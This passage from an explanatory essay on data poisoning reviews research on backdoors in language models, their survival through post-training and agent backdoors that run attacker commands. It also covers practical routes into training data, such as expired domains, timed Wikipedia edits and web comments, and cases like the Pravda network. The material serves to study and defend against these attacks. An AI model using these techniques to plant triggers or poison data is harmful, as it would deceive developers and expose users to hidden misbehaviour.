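perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(token *i* given the tokens before it))

If every token in a passage has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Perplexity is low for coherent prose and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages from outside its training data, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

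With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was well above that threshold in every model and exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. This more than twentyfold difference in share had no visible effect on the attack.

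The fault also appeared at a similar point in training for every model size, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents. The timing depended on how many poisoned documents the model had processed, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

### Why a fixed number matters

If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, adding clean data protects the developer. At 0.1 percent, and with documents as long as those in the experiment, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents against the smallest model and about 155,000 against the largest. But more clean data doesn't help if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, because he can use the same 250 against either model. Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger collection draws on more places where someone could plant a document. That depends on how documents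 get into a collection, which their experiments didn't test.

A fixed number is consistent with the result of Kearns and Li, who showed that an adversary needs a share of about *e* to force an error of *e*. Their *e* is the error over the whole population of genuine inputs. The adversary who invented taxi drivers needed one for every genuine taxi driver in the file. But a trigger marks out a group with no genuine members, so the poisoned documents have no genuine neighbours, like the lone record at *x* = 10 in the straight-line example. Errors in that group add almost nothing to the overall error, so the share the adversary needs is also close to zero.

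If no clean records contradict the poisoned ones, the number needed probably depends on how fast the model learns. Each training step changes the parameters slightly, and a new association takes a certain number of these changes to form. Souly and colleagues found signs of this when they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, so that fewer steps contained poison. The attack then needed more poisoned examples in total. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

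One weakness of the main experiment is that the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset a real dilution of the poisoned records by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data partly address this, because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size and gave similar results. But that range is much smaller than the twentyfold range in the main experiment.

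### Other faults and other kinds of training

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, because gibberish is easy to teach. They started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 percent. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Phrases resembling the trigger seldom caused the switch. In a related run, the poisoned model's accuracy on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

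They varied the amount of clean data more widely in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. When the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed changed little. They fitted a curve to these results and estimated that an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones and about 34 with 100,000. They warn that slightly different data could have produced a different curve.

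Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The German backdoor worked more than 80 percent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. At a high rate 20 poisoned examples were enough, while a low rate required 90.

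*SilentCall*, an independent study from September 2026, also supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but it arrives at a very different number. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a backdoor that makes a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90 percent, even when those examples made up almost half of the file. With about 1,000 or more, success was common. Sorting the runs by the percentage of poisoned examples instead showed no steady trend.

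The amount of clean data in that study varied only by a factor of four, so the study is a weaker test of the claim than the Llama runs. Clean data also helped keep the fault hidden. With too few clean examples, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, so adding too much poison exposed the attack.

In these experiments, a few dozen to about a thousand poisoned records were enough to plant a fault, depending on the fault, the model and the training method. The amount of clean data barely changes this number. The figure of 250 documents applies to one crude fault and is not a general threshold.

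### Does theory predict a constant number?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 bear on the question. Neither of them predicts a constant number, although one claims to explain it.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a classifier small enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a share *r* of one of two groups of records, shifts those records by a distance *s* in some direction, and gives them the other group's label. The shift is the trigger, and they ask how strong it must be for a given *r*.

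For a linear model, the poisoned records tilt the boundary by an amount proportional to *r* × *s*. An input with the trigger lies a further distance *s* along that tilt, so the total push towards the wrong answer is proportional to *r* × *s*². A neural network can also change what it measures about its inputs, which researchers call feature learning. In the solved example, it develops a detector that squares the trigger signal. The detector's strength grows with *r* × *s*², its response to a triggered input brings in another *s*², and the push becomes proportional to *r* × *s*⁴. To keep the push constant as the share shrinks, the attacker needs

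*s* ∝ *r*^(−1/2) without feature learning

*s* ∝ *r*^(−1/4) with feature learning

If the attacker cuts his share of the data by a factor of 10,000, he needs a trigger 100 times stronger against the linear model but only 10 times stronger against the one that learns features. In a test based on images of handwritten digits, with a poisoning rate of 1 percent and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time with feature learning and 15 percent without. Accuracy on clean inputs changed in proportion to *r*², which is negligible when *r* is small. This helps explain why accuracy tests miss backdoors.

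Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for what Souly and colleagues observed. It explains why a small share of poisoned data can plant a backdoor, but not why the number of poisoned records needed stays constant. Between the smallest and the largest language model, the poisoned share fell about 22-fold. By the formula, the trigger should have become about 2.2 times stronger to compensate, yet Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. If the trigger can't change, the formula implies that the poisoned share must stay constant, so the number of poisoned records has to grow in proportion to the data. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so the number of records never appears in it. It further assumes that the model's detector already has the right direction, rather than learning it in training, although a separate check with ordinary training came fairly close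 to that direction.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage instead. They trained language models on text with a known share *r* corrupted and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly followed a power law, *C* × *r*^*a*, where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results and *a* was not a whole number.

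That is odd, because the simplest theory gives *a* = 2. Training on clean data ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to *r*, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance, so it rises with *r*². Halder and colleagues proved that a different exponent requires some lack of smoothness. They found that one possible source is heavy-tailed data, where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples to contain the poison also discards some of the information in the clean ones, and the best compromise changes with the amount of poison.

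In their solvable example, the exponent depends on the number of examples relative to parameters and on *q*, which describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2). If examples are plentiful compared with parameters, it is 2 − 2/*q*. For *q* = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate would reduce the damage to about a quarter in the first case and about a twentieth in the second.

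Halder and colleagues' law is compatible with the claim about 250 documents, but it can't confirm or refute it because they did not measure backdoors. In both regimes, the general damage depends on the share of bad documents, so a fixed number of them does less general harm as the clean data grow. A backdoor planted by the same documents can keep its full strength while the general damage, which a developer might have noticed, shrinks.

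The claim that a constant number of poisoned records is enough therefore rests on experiments. A plausible explanation is that no clean record contradicts what the model learns about the trigger, but no one has yet proved a fixed count under realistic training conditions.

### Does the fault survive the rest of the training?

Before releasing a model, developers follow pretraining with post-training, in which the model learns to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and, increasingly, use tools. Post-training data is usually cleaner and more closely controlled than pretraining data. A backdoor planted through the pretraining data affects users only if it remains after post-training.

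Further training on clean data weakens backdoors. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though the backdoor had worked almost perfectly in every version at first. In the fine-tuning tests, a backdoor that Llama learned at the start had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples.

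They also tested a stand-in for safety training. Speaking German represented the bad behaviour, so they trained the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. With at least 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30 percent, and 2,000 examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. Real safety training might work as well against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it teaches models to refuse such requests. It doesn't teach them to avoid a planted behaviour that the developer hasn't thought of.

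Other studies found planted faults more persistent. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and three of four kinds of attack left measurable traces after post-training. Post-training mostly removed the fourth, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and found that standard safety training failed to remove them, especially in larger models. But they planted those backdoors after pretraining, with full control over the process, which someone posting web pages would not have.

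The most demanding test so far was on agents, which are language models whose output a computer runs as commands. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, and then put them through three stages of clean post-training. The planted fault was to run a command the attacker chose.

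The fault survived in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text in the user's request, 93 percent of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, and 51 percent of single attempts produced it. The share of prompts that produced the command at least once rose with model size, from 13 percent in the smallest model to 52 percent in the middle one and 93 percent in the largest. When the trigger was an odd string of characters, the largest model produced the command on only about 10 percent of prompts. The way the researchers wrote the poisoned documents mattered even more, and with another style the 93 percent fell to 3 percent.

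Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. In the standard test of ordinary command-line requests, no finished agent produced the attacker's command.

However, a rate of 0.1 percent meant about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data. The table shows the results with the odd string as the trigger, again as the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts after all the post-training.

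| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
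| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The attack never worked with 250 documents, and three further runs with the ordinary-looking trigger also failed. The rows higher in the table don't show a constant number either, since the same 50,000 documents gave 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent in the three models. The exact figures are uncertain because each row is a single training run. Even at the full poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, three repeated runs of the largest model with this trigger gave results ranging from 4 to 20 percent.

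These results contradict the broad idea that a few hundred documents can plant any fault in any finished product. They are compatible with the narrower finding of Souly and colleagues, because that study measured gibberish during pretraining, while an agent has to produce one exact command after three rounds of training on other things. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out the limits of the original experiment, which showed gibberish rather than, for instance, data theft, and used models much smaller than the leading ones.

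In the study by Hu and colleagues, the fault grew stronger with every increase in model size, up to 4 billion parameters, the largest model they could afford. If that trend continues, the leading models are more vulnerable than any of the models in these experiments. But the leading models also go through much longer post-training, which might remove more of the fault. Hardly anyone outside the companies that build them could afford to test this.

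### False facts instead of triggers

Poisoned text can also do harm without any trigger by teaching a model falsehoods, an obvious worry in medicine. In a small, early study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tested BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, and a version they had fine-tuned on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients. They trained both models on poisoned answers that contained an unsuitable drug name. The poisoned models used the planted names far more often than the clean models did, while automatic measures of fluency and coherence barely changed. The test had only 44 basic questions, and the researchers counted planted words without judging how dangerous the advice would be.

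Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*. They took The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining, and replaced a small part of it with false but plausible medical articles written by an existing language model. They then trained new models on the altered text. Clinicians judged whether the models' answers could harm a patient, without knowing which answers came from a poisoned model.

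In the run with the least poisoned data, the researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with misinformation about vaccines. The 2,000 articles this required cost about 5 dollars to produce. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model produced 4.8 percent more harmful content than a clean one. The poisoned models did as well as clean models on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. Those benchmarks are largely exam-style questions, which a model can answer correctly and still repeat falsehoods about vaccines when it writes freely.

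An increase of 4.8 percent is small compared with the effect of a backdoor that works almost every time. But nobody has to supply a trigger, so any patient who asks about vaccines may get the false answer.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. This estimate keeps the poisoned share of the data fixed at 0.001 percent. If the number of documents mattered instead, 2,000 would be enough. The fixed share looks like the safer assumption for misinformation, because the false articles, like the invented taxi drivers, have to compete with genuine records, and a larger collection holds more true statements about vaccines.

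## How do poisoned records get into training data, and has it happened?

Alber and colleagues put their false vaccine articles into the training data themselves, as Souly and colleagues did with their 250 documents. Real attackers seldom have such access. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that a large literature on poisoning assumes an attacker who can change the training data, and they set out to test how an attacker could do so. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset collected from the web.

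### Five routes into the data

An attacker can get poisoned records into training data through user feedback, contributed records, acquired data, an insider or the open web. These routes differ mainly in how much of each record the attacker controls.

| Route | What the attacker must control | What he usually can't control |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback and saved conversations | One or more user accounts | The other half of the record, and which records the developer keeps |
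| Contributed records | A role that lets him submit records | Which submissions the developer accepts |
| Purchased or merged datasets | The seller's data, or a file that developers download | How much of the file the developer uses |
| Insiders | An employee's access to the stored data | Later checks by colleagues |
| The open web | Some text or pictures on pages that a crawler visits | Whether those pages end up in the training data |

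The broker with his 500 invented borrowers poisons the data through contributed records. When a system learns from feedback, one person often controls only part of a record. A user who clicks "report spam" sets the label of a message that somebody else wrote. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, the attackers wrote the messages but could not choose the labels.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two ways that developers collect data for fine-tuning chatbots. Some accept finished examples, which lets an attacker write both the question and the answer. Others save conversations with their own chatbot, so an attacker writes only the questions and the developer's model writes the answers. Their attacker wanted the fine-tuned model to reveal other contributors' questions, and he knew only the subject area of the training data. Planting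 50 examples raised the share of these questions that he could recover almost word for word from 2.4 to 8.8 percent in a 14-billion-parameter model. This was a laboratory test, but one patient user could supply 50 examples.

An attacker who supplies a dataset can have full control of both its features and its labels. A developer who buys the dataset or downloads it from a public site may check little beyond its format. Finished models from outside sources carry the same risk. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

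An insider can change records after the developer has checked them. Carlini and colleagues leave this case out and propose defences that rely on the dataset's maintainers being honest. If an insider alters a record before the maintainer computes its digital fingerprint, the fingerprint will match the altered record.

### Buying an expired domain

Carlini and colleagues looked for ways a stranger could be sure of getting his data into training sets collected from the open web, where he has the least control. They found one in how developers share large image collections. Many of these collections are lists of web addresses and captions rather than images, because storing the images is expensive and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list.

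Domain names are rented by the year. If the owner of a photography site stops paying, anyone can buy the name and serve new pictures in place of the old ones. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and the developer gets another. The captions in the list don't change, so the attacker controls the features but not the labels, though he can choose which names to buy based on their captions.

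In 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71 percent of the images in LAION-400M, a popular collection, and 1.51 percent of those in another, COYO-700M. Some of these domains were for sale at ordinary prices, and for less than 60 dollars a year an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of either collection, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. According to the paper's text, 1,000 dollars would have given an attacker control of 0.02 to 0.79 percent of each of ten datasets. The paper's table, which also includes three newer datasets, lists minimum values from 0.01 to 0.61 percent.

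Older lists contain more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domains had expired before its release. On the day it came out, an attacker could have bought enough of those domains to control 0.1 percent of its images for under 1,000 dollars.

This attack works only if people still download the pictures. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

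They then tested the damage by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the collection, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image model on the result. The replaced pictures were all on domains that were for sale. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time, and it got a harmless picture flagged as unsafe for work more than 90 percent of the time.

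Someone could have carried out this attack years earlier, so Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose owners and images had both changed. In a collection of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, they found one such domain, which a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements. They found no case in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the millions of domains whose images had changed. Six of the datasets now include fingerprints of the original images, so developers can detect replaced images.

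### Editing Wikipedia before the snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. A false sentence that is in an article when the software copies it stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer deletes it from the site five minutes later.

The attacker therefore needs to know when the software will copy a given article. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, a snapshot of the English edition took nearly a day, and the software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. From earlier snapshots, they could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach an article. They called timing an edit this way frontrunning.

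A malicious edit must be made before the snapshot software copies the page, but if it is made too early, editors may revert it first. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, rather than edits of their own, to measure how long bad edits last. They found that about 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour. Combining these reversion times with the error in their predictions of when pages would be copied, they estimated that with the best timing, 6.5 percent of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. Estimates for other language editions ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Copy times were often easier to predict for smaller editions because the software copied them faster and their size changed less between snapshots.

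The 6.5 percent estimate assumes that an attacker makes one attempt on every article. Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to get that far, because Wikipedia blocks accounts that edit in bulk. The estimate is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 attempts for 250 edits to survive, and moderators would probably notice. But an attacker who cares about one obscure article could try again at the next snapshot.

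### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is also a tiny part of a modern language model's training data. It makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of pretraining text, while 97 percent come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could poison the Common Crawl portion by posting comments on ordinary websites, without owning any of the sites or knowing which pages a developer will use.

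They split the chance that a poisoned comment reaches the training data into three factors:

*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives extraction) × *P*(page survives filtering)

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and detected comment sections on 3.4 percent of them.

The second factor is whether the software that turns a web page into plain text keeps the poisoned text, since it discards menus and other material around the main content. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues used stored copies, replacing existing comments with poisoned ones that averaged 37.5 words. The software kept 71.9 percent of the poisoned comments.

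The third factor combines several filters from the Dolma 3 project. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8 percent of the pages. Of those, 40.4 percent passed a check for English, and 47.1 percent of the English pages passed a text-quality classifier. Together, the filters kept 5.5 percent of the pages.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. Most of the pages would have failed the filters anyway, since only 7.2 percent passed with their original comments. The filters judge a page as a whole, so a false comment is more likely to pass if it appears below a well-written article. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite comments to get them past the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

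At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would need 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But that figure includes pages without comment sections, which an attacker would skip. If he visits only pages with comment sections, his chance per page is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent, so he needs about 6,300 successful posts.

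Posting is harder than the simulation suggests, because many sites require an account and others have moderators or spam filters that don't show up in a stored copy of the page. In a separate count of pages with comments, at most about 23 percent accepted posts from people without an account. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages an attacker could use, and that other developers' filters may give different results.

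It is also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, and nobody has shown that 250 comments of 37.5 words would plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 1.2 percent of the gibberish attacks survived. A trigger phrase for unlocking harmful answers survived in 6.7 percent of documents, and plain claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3 percent.

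Advertisements failed as a route into training data, although advertisers can also put text on thousands of sites they don't own. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores the page without running it. When they opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, three quarters of the slots held a frame whose contents the surrounding page can't read, and the little text that appeared came from the advertising platforms, not the advertisers.

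### How much poisoned comments change a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text containing poisoned comments that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model new statements favouring the attacker's choice, and the same statements with the names swapped. A model with no preference should assign a higher probability to the attacker's version about half the time.

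The models were first pretrained on web text with the comments mixed in, then fine-tuned on clean examples of questions and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. The table shows how much the comments raised the attacker's score when they made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Increase after pretraining (percentage points) | Increase after instruction tuning (percentage points) | Share of the effect that remained |
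|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining on these comments shifted all the models by a similar amount, but instruction tuning removed most of the shift in the larger ones. The comments looked like transcripts of a chat with an AI assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Comments written as ordinary prose worked just as well in pretraining, but after instruction tuning their effect was 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest. Each comparison of two rivals used only 20 new statements, so differences of one or two points mean little.

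Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size, but their planted command depended on a trigger that no clean text contradicted. Clean text can contradict a general liking for Citroën, which may be why the liking faded.

The experiments also used a lot of poisoned text. Even at the lowest rate, 0.001 percent, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. If 4 percent of comments survived, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 to get that many into the training data. That amount of poisoned text raised the score by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it. The experiments show that comments can reach the training data and can shift a model in pretraining, but they give much less reason to think that users of a finished chatbot would notice the effect.

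### When a chatbot just reads a false page

Most reports of poisoned chatbots involve false web pages, a simpler problem than poisoned training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The software adds text from a few pages to the user's question and gives it all to the model. If one of the pages is false, the answer may be false too, even though nobody has changed the training data or the model's parameters. Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation, and a false page in the search results is called contaminated retrieval.

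Contaminated retrieval, like the doctored application form in the loan example, is a bad input to an unchanged model. It can take effect minutes after someone publishes the page and stop when the page disappears from the search results. A poisoned record has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and deleting the original page after that does not change the trained model.

Retrieved articles can strongly affect a model's answers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked models about territorial disputes and supplied articles from the state media of the countries involved. The answers shifted towards the claims of whichever country's media the system had retrieved, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

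One way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question with web search switched off. If the false answer disappears, the page was probably the cause. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or made it up.

### Tay, spam reports and sabotage campaigns

The oldest famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours because it had started posting offensive messages after contact with hostile users. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) lists Tay as an example of data poisoning, which assumes that the system learned from the abuse. The messages and the users' part in them are documented, but it is less clear how far Tay's parameters had changed, because a chatbot can also repeat what a user has just typed.

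Spam filters offer a clearer example of deliberate attacks on training. Elie Bursztein, who worked on fighting abuse at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had recently made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. Each report used a feedback button to put a false label on a real message. His account is evidence that spammers tried this, but it doesn't show how much they changed the filter.

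Some people now poison data as a protest. Nightshade lets artists alter their pictures almost invisibly before posting them, so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong thing. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that artists have embraced the tool, but that doesn't show it has damaged any commercial image generator. Any damage would depend on how many altered pictures a developer collects and whether its filters remove them.

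A more ambitious project called Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of faulty computer code. The project publicly states that it wants to damage AI systems. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that an anonymous source claimed its members work for major US AI companies, but this rests on that source's word. Landymore also notes that nobody knows how many sites will join or whether AI companies can easily filter out the code. Buggy code without a trigger is also diluted by an enormous amount of working code.

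A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, also created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was getting DuckDuckGo's AI search feature to state in a summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The model more likely summarised a false post than learned the claim in training, because AI search summaries normally draw on pages that the search engine has just found. AdNews presents the incident as poisoning of language models, but doesn't report the model repeating the claim without search results, as it would if its training had been poisoned.

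### The Pravda network

The most widely discussed allegation concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. Estimates of its size range from about 150 to more than 190 sites, and researchers later counted 3.6 million articles from 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the sites write nothing of their own and collect material from sources such as Russian state media.

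The network published so many articles for so few apparent readers that researchers suspected it was writing for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for this. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. They inferred this purpose from the documented volume of articles.

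In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions. Other accounts then presented this as a finding about training data. Meduza (2025) put "training data" in its headline, although the NewsGuard passage it quoted refers to "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, stated as fact that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. If the chatbots were searching the web during the test, their answers can't establish that the articles were in their training data.

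*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, tested four popular chatbots in April 2025 and found a much smaller problem. The researchers asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers, about 8 percent, but used them to support a false claim in only four.

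Part of the gap comes from how the two groups chose their questions and counted the answers. The study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But the study asked only 13 questions, so its own 5 percent is not a reliable estimate for chatbots in general either.

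The researchers conclude that scarce information, rather than successful grooming, explains most of what they saw. Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that matched stories on the network's sites and that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers call these gaps data voids. For example, a chatbot that searches for an obscure claim about a laboratory in Armenia may find only the site that invented it.

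The evidence fits this explanation, but the two causes can occur together. Lawfare treats accidental exposure and deliberate grooming as separate problems and puts the Pravda network in the second group. A network that publishes millions of articles can fill a gap on purpose, and the chatbot's search will look the same whether the gap was filled deliberately or by accident. The study tested the chatbots through their ordinary websites, with web search available, so it can show that retrieval explains the citations but can't exclude a smaller effect on the models themselves.

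The articles could plausibly get into training data through Wikipedia and X. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in notes that users of X attach to misleading posts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the developers of an open European language model removed the network's domains from their web data because of this risk. None of this shows that the network has changed a commercial model. Showing that would require comparing the model with a version trained without the articles.

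### State media

Waight, Yang and colleagues made such a comparison for Chinese state media in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

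They then continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The training had changed the model itself, with no retrieval involved. Documents seen at the end of training probably have more effect than the same documents spread throughout it, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on commercial systems.

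The evidence for commercial models is indirect. They completed distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 percent of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. In 75.3 percent of comparisons, human judges who didn't know which answer was which rated the answer to a question in Chinese as more favourable to China than the answer to the same question in English. Other differences between Chinese and English text could account for some of that.

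This is poisoning only if the Chinese government wrote its news to influence AI systems; otherwise, the training data is just contaminated. Waight and colleagues don't claim that the government had this intent, and it was using news to persuade people long before language models existed.

The amount of contamination also depends on what honest publishers do. Li and colleagues traced state media in FineWeb, another large collection of web text. They counted both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters as state media. The government-controlled share of English-language state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Part of the increase came from more government-controlled pages around 2016. The researchers attribute the sharp rise after 2024 mainly to independent publishers starting to block the crawlers that collect training data. State media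 of both kinds made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, but 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages.

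## Why does small crafted noise fool a model, and other models with it?

An attacker who can't get anything into the training data can still change the inputs of the finished model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how little he needs to change. They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label:

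minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *t*

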